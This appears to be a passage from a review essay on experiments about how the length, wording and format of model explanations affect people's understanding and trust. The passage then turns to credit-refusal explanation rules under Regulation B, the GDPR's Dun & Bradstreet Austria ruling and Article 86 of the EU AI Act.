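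In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite. They showed 49 people written explanations of a model that predicts heart disease. The short version gave only the rule that applied to one patient, for example that he was at high risk because of his weight and drinking. The long version listed every rule that led to a high-risk prediction and said which one the patient matched. Participants then marked the features they thought had mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.07 with the short version and 0.19 with the long one. For more complicated models, the average errors were 0.13 and 0.30.

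The scoring explains at least part of this difference. After a short explanation, only the features in that patient's rule counted as the correct answer, but after a long one, the correct answer was every feature in the model. A participant who read in a long explanation that the patient matched rule 4, and marked only the features in rule 4, would have lost points for a sensible answer. The two versions also explained different models. The result is weak evidence that extra rules confuse people, and it doesn't contradict Kulesza and colleagues, who tested whether people could describe the whole system.

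Some of the errors came from wording. Participants often picked the wrong one of several cholesterol measures. The harder explanations also used "even if", as in "high risk even if cholesterol is not high". About half or more of the participants left out the feature that followed those words, which Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute to the phrase's ambiguity. A bank that wrote "we would have refused you even if your debts were lower" could easily leave an applicant unsure whether her debts counted.

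### More words, more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations help people judge a language model's answers. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, models from 2022 to 2024, answered multiple-choice and trivia questions. In the experiment on length, 179 people read each answer with a long explanation, a short one or none, and estimated the probability that it was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Answers with no explanation had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

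People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that people gave a higher confidence estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

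The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they could have helped. Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked at only those responses whose wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") happened to match the model's internal probability. People distinguished right from wrong answers better with these responses than with the models' ordinary explanations. A short, accurate statement of certainty may therefore help readers more than additional reasons would.

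A newer experiment suggests a middle length might be best. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people 15 reasoning problems with answers of 42 to 150 words, which GPT-5 wrote in August 2025. In seven of the answers, the researchers changed the conclusion to a wrong one but left the reasoning unchanged. Planting errors makes sense with a strong model, because if the model is nearly always right, people who trust every answer look as discerning as people who check. The study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) was also designed to avoid this problem.

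Participants caught an estimated 54% of the medium-length wrong answers (95% interval 36–71%), compared with 25% of the short ones (13–42%) and 31% of the long ones (17–49%). These intervals are wide, and Friedman and colleagues divided the answers into three length groups only after generating them. There were only seven wrong answers, just over two per group on average, so one easy problem could have produced the higher rate for medium-length answers.

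Shortening an explanation by skipping steps can leave a flaw that readers don't notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted different kinds of flaw in chains of reasoning and asked people to find them. Participants overlooked the flaw and still reported high trust in the answer or agreement with it in 27.5% of trials with a missing step, compared with 14.5% of trials with a contradiction. A missing step is harder to spot than a contradiction because the reader has to know the subject to notice that something is absent.

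### Length and content change together

None of these experiments changed only the number of words while keeping the causes in the explanation the same. Steyvers and colleagues got their short explanations by telling the model to use as few words as possible, which also changed the content. On a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the shorter explanation was also a worse argument. In the long one, the model correctly wrote that the carts move off at the same velocity because they are joined. In the short one, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false (momentum is).

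The same problem affects *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), which used brief and extensive versions of the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The brief version contained the first minimal piece of reasoning that could support the decision, while the extensive version had to give three reasons. If people trust the extensive version more, they may be responding to the number of reasons rather than the length.

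Lage and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of length when they compared concepts defined separately with concepts written out in full. Both versions expressed the same logic, and people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when they didn't have to look up a definition. But the versions differed in layout as well as in the amount of text, so the comparison shows only that the same causes can take more or less time to read.

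*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't remove the effect of length from their results. It tested whether explanations could lead people to choose more sustainable options. Differences in word count did not reliably predict the choices, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The paper reports this as a check but does not adjust its main results for length. Describing a benefit makes an explanation longer, so the adjustment would remove part of what the experiment was testing.

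That is a good objection to a statistical correction after the fact, but researchers could still fix the content in advance. They could write the applicant's full list of points in 40 words and again in 120, with the same penalties and cut-off in both, and ask people the five questions in the table above. If accuracy were the same, the extra words would only have added reading time.

The bank may not need to choose one length. Kulesza and colleagues suggest giving people a concrete explanation first and letting them ask for the more abstract details. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* describes an experiment that varied both the amount of detail and whether people received it all at once or gradually, and reports that the effect of one depended on the other. A refusal letter could open with the sentence about debts and a year in the job, with the full list of points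 underneath.

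## Ratings of clarity and trust

Hase and Bansal found no clear relation between students' ratings of explanations and how well they predicted a model. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised students' confidence far more than their accuracy. So if the bank skipped these tests and only asked applicants whether they understood the letter and trust the decision, it might not learn how well they can predict the system.

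### Adding text to a display

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured how people's ratings change when a language model explains a technical display in words. In August 2026 they recruited 128 online participants to rate seven displays. These included a biography with shaded words, a LIME chart of heart-attack risk, a heatmap over a circuit board, and a beeswarm plot, which shows the SHAP scores for a whole dataset as clouds of coloured dots.

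Each participant rated every display twice, once without an accompanying text and once with one written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. Half the participants saw all the displays without the text first, and the other half saw them all with it first. The text described what the AI system did, how to read the display and what the display showed in that case. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement that they trusted its prediction.

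The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven displays, least for the biography (0.19 points), which people already found easy, and most for the circuit board (0.53 points). People who seldom used explanation tools gained more. In an earlier study with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, the gains were 0.43 points for perceived understanding and 0.30 for perceived trust.

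Individual results varied a lot around the average. About 56% of participants gave higher ratings of understanding with the text, 19% gave the same ratings and 26% gave lower ones. The median change was only 0.14 points, equivalent to one extra point on one of the seven displays.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether people read the displays correctly, so these gains are in how well people felt they understood. Some of that feeling seems to have come from very little reading. The circuit board display had the largest gain, and its text has about 190 words, which would take roughly 45 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to enter the ratings, so most people can't have read the whole text. The sentence explaining the colours may have been all they needed, or they may have been reassured by having any explanation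 at all.

People who saw the texts in the first round rated their understanding at 3.91 on average. In the second round they saw the same displays without the texts, and their ratings fell to about 3.66, not far above the 3.56 from people who had never seen a text. This suggests that the texts did not teach them much about how to read the displays, because most of that gain should have lasted for a few minutes. However, the displays may have seemed harder by comparison with the versions that had text.

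### A less certain gain in trust

Participants who rated a display alone and then again with a text may have guessed that the researchers hoped for a higher rating the second time. Truss and colleagues therefore also compared only the first-round ratings, when half the participants had texts and half did not. The table shows the gains in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Perceived understanding | Perceived trust |
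|---|---|---|
| Same people, with and without text | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.48) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Different people, first round only | 0.35 (0.11 to 0.59) | 0.10 (−0.13 to 0.32) |

In the first-round data, the gain in understanding was unchanged, but the gain in trust was no longer distinguishable from zero. Truss and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data. But the estimated gain in trust also fell by more than half, and a gain of 0.26 would have been statistically significant even with the wider margin of error. The first-round data are compatible with both no effect on trust and a gain of 0.26.

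People whose ratings of understanding rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust. Truss and colleagues calculate that this link accounts for 0.24 of the 0.26 points. But each person gave both ratings on the same page, so someone who liked the text could have rated both higher. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it.

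Some texts also gave people a reason to trust the system that was unrelated to understanding it. The text about the circuit board ended with the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Three of the seven texts included performance figures, one of them unfavourable. Without those three displays, the gains were 0.33 and 0.22, so the figures explain little of the effect. But GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to end every text with how the display helps users, which is closer to promotion than to explanation.

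Participants felt they understood more when they had both the text and the display. Everyone who read a text also saw the display, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer words to highlights.

### Clear explanations that people over-interpret

Small and colleagues designed questions to show whether readers notice what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues later reported the results of such a test with 200 people in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*.

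The study used four kinds of explanation: the structure of the model, a map of which inputs lead to which output, a counterfactual, and a ranking of features by importance. All came from two kinds of simple model that people can inspect directly, so the explanations were faithful and any misunderstanding came from the reader. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it gave and one about information it didn't. They also rated their confidence and how easy the explanation was to understand.

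People understood the feature rankings and the maps best but also over-interpreted them most often. The counterfactuals and model structures were harder to understand, but people were less likely to read too much into them. On a loan form, an applicant might correctly see that her debts have the darkest shading and then assume that paying off $2,000 would help, which the shading doesn't show. She could also misread a counterfactual. If the bank tells her that she would have been approved with $5,000 less debt, she may conclude that debt was the most important factor, although the counterfactual doesn't rank the factors.

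The confidence ratings were a useful guide to understanding only for statements about information that the explanation gave. On these, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly. On statements about information that it left out, people who misinterpreted the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. If the bank asked applicants only whether the shaded form was clear, those who had read too much into it might give some of the best ratings.

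Each kind of explanation had its own statements, so some of the differences may depend on how tempting a particular false conclusion was. The four kinds differed in content as well as format, so the result is not a comparison of words with pictures.

People can also underrate their own understanding. According to Xuan and colleagues, Cheng and others found that people scored higher on a test of how well they understood a university admissions algorithm when they could see its workings, but did not feel that they understood it better, possibly because they had too much information to take in. Bove and others found that giving people several counterfactuals improved both their tested understanding and their satisfaction. Since ratings and test results agree in some cases and not in others, the only way to know whether they agree for a particular system is to test people's understanding.

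### Longer words look more important

Readers can misjudge how important a word was to a model even when highlighting is meant to show this. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from online reviews with every word shaded. The workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it had been to the model, which produced 7,500 ratings.

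Schuff and colleagues assigned the shading at random, so it had no connection with the meaning or length of the words. They then fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{shade}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + u_{\text{person}}.$$

Each $f$ is a curve estimated from the ratings, and $u_{\text{person}}$ accounts for each person's general tendency to rate high or low. If readers relied only on the shading, every curve except $f_1$ would be flat.

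Ratings also varied with several other factors. People gave lower ratings to short words, and higher ratings when the sentence was short or the word expressed strong feeling. Their ratings changed over the course of the experiment too. Word length probably matters because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Strong feeling may matter because people expect a model that judges reviews to give weight to the same words they would.

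Word length also affected the ratings when Schuff and colleagues used real scores from Integrated Gradients, and in a German fact-checking task. This suggests that the effect did not arise only because people noticed that random shading made no sense and started to rely on their own judgement.

Adjusting the colours to compensate for people's predicted errors reduced the drift over time, and replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. This suggests that the bank could print a bar beside each entry to show its importance. On a shaded form, "number of late payments in the past year" could look more important than "debts" just because it takes up more space.

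An applicant who misjudges the shading this way has no reason to suspect her mistake, so she could truthfully rate the form as clear, and her rating would not reveal the mistake.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Trust in a system is useful only if the system is reliable. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, doctors and medical students accepted wrong advice about X-rays more often when it came with a written explanation than when it came with a map highlighting parts of the image. In court, misplaced trust could lead someone to accept a wrong ruling.

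The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. They then answered questions on seven-point scales.

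With an explanation, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect. The release mentions no test of whether participants understood the explanations.

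A general explanation of how an AI system works reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 for an explanation of the recommendation. A general explanation can't show a litigant whether the system made a mistake in her own case, so much of the reduction probably came from reassurance about the process. That reassurance would discourage people with good grounds for appeal as well as people without them.

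Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions and 100 of them are wrong. The table uses invented figures to compare two explanations that reduce appeals by the same amount.

| Explanation | Appeals against the 100 wrong decisions | Appeals against the 900 right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Reassures everyone | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Helps people recognise errors | 80 | 320 | 400 |

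Both explanations prevent 100 appeals, but 60 wrong decisions go unchallenged with the first and 20 with the second. A survey that reported only the average intention to appeal would not show this difference. To detect it, researchers would have to include both right and wrong decisions and check whether people appealed against the wrong ones more often.

An appeal can also have value beyond correcting a mistake. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* describes theories that letting people contest a decision respects their dignity, either as individuals who can reason for themselves or as members of a community. If these theories are right, a court that used explanations mainly to reduce appeals could make litigants feel respected while discouraging them from using a right that exists partly out of respect for them.

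People who imagine losing a case also don't face the cost of an appeal or the consequences of accepting the decision. Better evidence may take some time to arrive. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers and public bodies evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how individuals in the UK were affected when AI helped to triage, advise on or decide their own cases.

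### Would an empty explanation work as well?

If a general explanation reassures people almost as much as a specific one, an explanation with no information might reassure them too. For example, the bank could write a sentence that is worded as a reason but tells the applicant nothing new: "We refused your application because our system assessed it and concluded that we should refuse it."

Researchers call empty explanations "placebic", after the placebo in a drug trial. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and others that examined whether people would misplace their trust in them. Including them in an experiment helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any explanation. If applicants rated their trust at 3.6 with no explanation, 3.9 with an empty one and 4.0 with a real one, only 0.1 of the 0.4-point gain would come from the content.

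Truss and colleagues had no group with empty texts, and the release about the court study mentions none. Their results therefore can't show how much of the increase in trust depended on what the explanations contained. Lukassen and colleagues used a placebo narrative as a similar control, but their judges were language models.

### What the bank can use ratings for

Ratings are the right measure when the bank wants to know how applicants feel, because only applicants can report whether a refusal letter seemed respectful or whether they would read another like it. Low ratings can also show that a display needs work before anyone runs a more expensive test. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, the beeswarm plot got the lowest rating for understanding of the seven displays when people saw it alone (3.11), which is a good reason not to send one to loan applicants.

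Ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful or whether applicants have understood it. To choose between a sentence and a shaded form, the bank could add two questions like those of Xuan and colleagues to its survey. It could ask applicants whether their debts counted against them, which both explanations state, and whether paying off $2,000 would have changed the decision, which neither states. If applicants rated the shaded form clearer but were more likely to answer the second question with a confident and unjustified "yes", the bank should not choose that form based on its ratings.

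## Reasons given under credit and data-protection law

In the United States, a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. European Union law gives people a similar right over automated decisions. Both also protect applicants by barring lenders from using certain data.

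### From points to reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, publishes the current rule as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. It can't just say that she didn't meet a qualifying score or its internal standards, so the rule excludes explanations that only repeat the system's output.

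The bank must name the principal reasons, so it has to decide which factors mattered most. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, describes two acceptable ways to do this with credit scores. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she fell furthest short. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

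The table applies both methods to the scorecard described earlier, with invented averages.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −20 | −14 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Debts | −20 | −8 | 12 | −10 | 10 |
| Time in job | −15 | −6 | 9 | −3 | 12 |

The first method ranks her debts first, her time in the job second and her late payments last, and the second method reverses that order. If the bank gave only two reasons, it would leave out her late payments under the first method and her debts under the second. For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in their baseline.

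The bank must give every principal reason, but the rule doesn't set a number of reasons or a minimum shortfall. The CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but cites no evidence for this.

If an applicant fails the scorecard, the bank's reasons for refusing her must come from the scorecard. If she passes but the loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses her, the bank must give reasons from both.

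If the bank used a credit score from an outside agency, another law requires it to give her a second list, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. This list explains the agency's score, not the bank's decision, so the bank must still give its own reasons.

### The standard wording

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample notices that lenders can copy. One is a checklist of 23 reasons, with a space for others. For this applicant, the bank could tick "Excessive obligations in relation to income", "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Length of employment".

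These phrases name the factors but not how each one counted. The CFPB doesn't require more, and allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Even with all three boxes ticked, the woman couldn't tell whether lower debts would be enough for approval or how long she would have to stay in her job, both of which she could have worked out from the full list of points.

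Another sample letter, for lenders that use credit scoring, lists the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants". This accurately describes the calculation, since both methods compare her with other people. But she probably wants to know what would get her approved, and a comparison with the average applicant doesn't tell her that.

The rules are stricter about faithfulness. A lender must disclose the factors it actually used. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must name it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender also can't choose a reason from the checklist that is only close to the real one. A lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it didn't use.

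### When the model has no points

Both of the CFPB's methods for choosing reasons assume that each factor has its own points. An opaque model produces only a total score, so the lender has to use an attribution method to divide it among the factors. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar, but that standard is hard to apply when neither of its own methods works on the model.

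Like shading, the short phrases also hide whether two factors were both needed for a refusal or either was enough.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) considered whether lenders that use AI could rely on the sample checklist even when the reasons on it didn't accurately describe their real reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

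The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published that April, amended other parts of the regulation but not the section on reasons. That section makes no exception for models that are hard to explain, and the warning against ticking the nearest box still answers the question in the second circular. Lenders still have to follow the regulation, though they no longer have the agency's advice on how it applies to AI.

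### The phone contract in Vienna

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, it also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the reason for the refusal.

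The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have had to list scores it calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

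In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the data of CK, the person it had assessed. The explanation has to be concise, easy to understand and clear about which of her data the company used. A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't use either. The court reasoned that CK needed to understand the decision to give her view and contest it, which are separate rights under the GDPR. A company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its calculation is too complicated to explain.

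The court also suggested that a national court could find an explanation clear enough if it tells someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank might write, "We would have approved you with debts below 40% of your income and a year in your present job." This is much more useful to the loan applicant than three ticked boxes.

But the court didn't specify which changes a company should report. The loan applicant would also pass with debts below 40% and one late payment instead of two, but that option isn't in the sentence. A company could even report a change that nobody can make, such as being ten years older, and leave out an easier one.

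The company had argued that a fuller answer would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company that makes this objection must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may receive. Austria's general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure also lets the regulator or court compare the explanation with the calculation, which CK could not do from a short description.

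This right covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier ruling, from 2023, the same court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by buying its scores from an agency. The rule probably wouldn't cover a decision by a loan officer who gives the score little weight and makes her own judgement.

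### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86 covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, the person affected can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right.

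Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments in 2026 changed the timetable for high-risk systems, so lenders may have to comply from a different date.

| | Regulation B | GDPR after the ruling | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit refusals, by a person or a model | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Decisions based on most listed high-risk systems, with significant adverse effects |
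| What the person can learn | The principal reasons | How the system used her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| How different data would change the result | Not required | A national court may accept this as a clear explanation | Not mentioned |

### Rules that forbid the data

A bank may still use a factor that it has to explain, but a restriction removes the factor from the decision. Under the CFPB's current rules, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against her. It may not use race, religion, national origin, sex or marital status as a variable. The GDPR also limits automated decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

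The expert in CK's case listed her date of birth, address and sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose if it had used them. A full explanation would have told CK whether her sex affected her score, but a ban like the American one would have kept sex out of the scores of all customers, whether or not they asked for an explanation.

However, correlated data can defeat the purpose of a ban even when the lender obeys it. Suppose a bank has 500 applicants from each of two ethnic groups. Its model doesn't use ethnicity, but it takes off 15 points for living in a certain district, where 400 applicants from the first group and 100 from the second live. The penalty affects 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The model could learn this penalty from past repayments without anyone at the bank intending it.

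An explanation won't necessarily reveal the problem. If the district is a principal reason for a refusal, the notice must name it, but that doesn't show the applicant how the penalty affects the two groups. Someone has to compare the groups' results, and for that the bank needs to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity. A ban on collecting this data would make the comparison harder, but a law can bar lenders from using the data to judge applicants and still allow the comparison. Regulation B, for example, has an exception that lets lenders use otherwise barred information to test themselves.

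Until July 2026, Regulation B also included an "effects test", under which a practice that was neutral on its face could be unlawful if it had a discriminatory effect and the lender couldn't justify it. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed this test, so neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The 15-point penalty would be unlawful if the bank had chosen the district to keep out one ethnic group, but apparently not if the model had learned the pattern from its data.

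The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no wording about effects, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims based on a practice's effects. The main evidence that the Act allows such claims is a 1976 Senate report, which explained that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Act allows them.

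Two lawsuits challenge the amendments to Regulation B. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the amended rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and that the parties to the first case will file arguments until January 2027. Rouzer (2026) announced the second case on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The amended rule was still in effect on November 8, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

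### Whether applicants can use the reasons

These laws are based on the assumption that people can understand the reasons they receive and act on them. The experiments described earlier provide only indirect evidence on whether they can. An applicant could read too much into a list of principal reasons, as Xuan and colleagues' participants did with rankings of factors. But neither that experiment nor the study of imagined court rulings followed people after a real credit refusal to see whether they corrected a mistake in their records or later got a loan.

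A lender could test this more directly by sending every refused applicant the required reasons and adding, for a randomly chosen half, a sentence about a change that would have led to approval. It could then ask both groups whether each of several other changes would have been enough, check their answers against the model, and record who reapplied and was approved.
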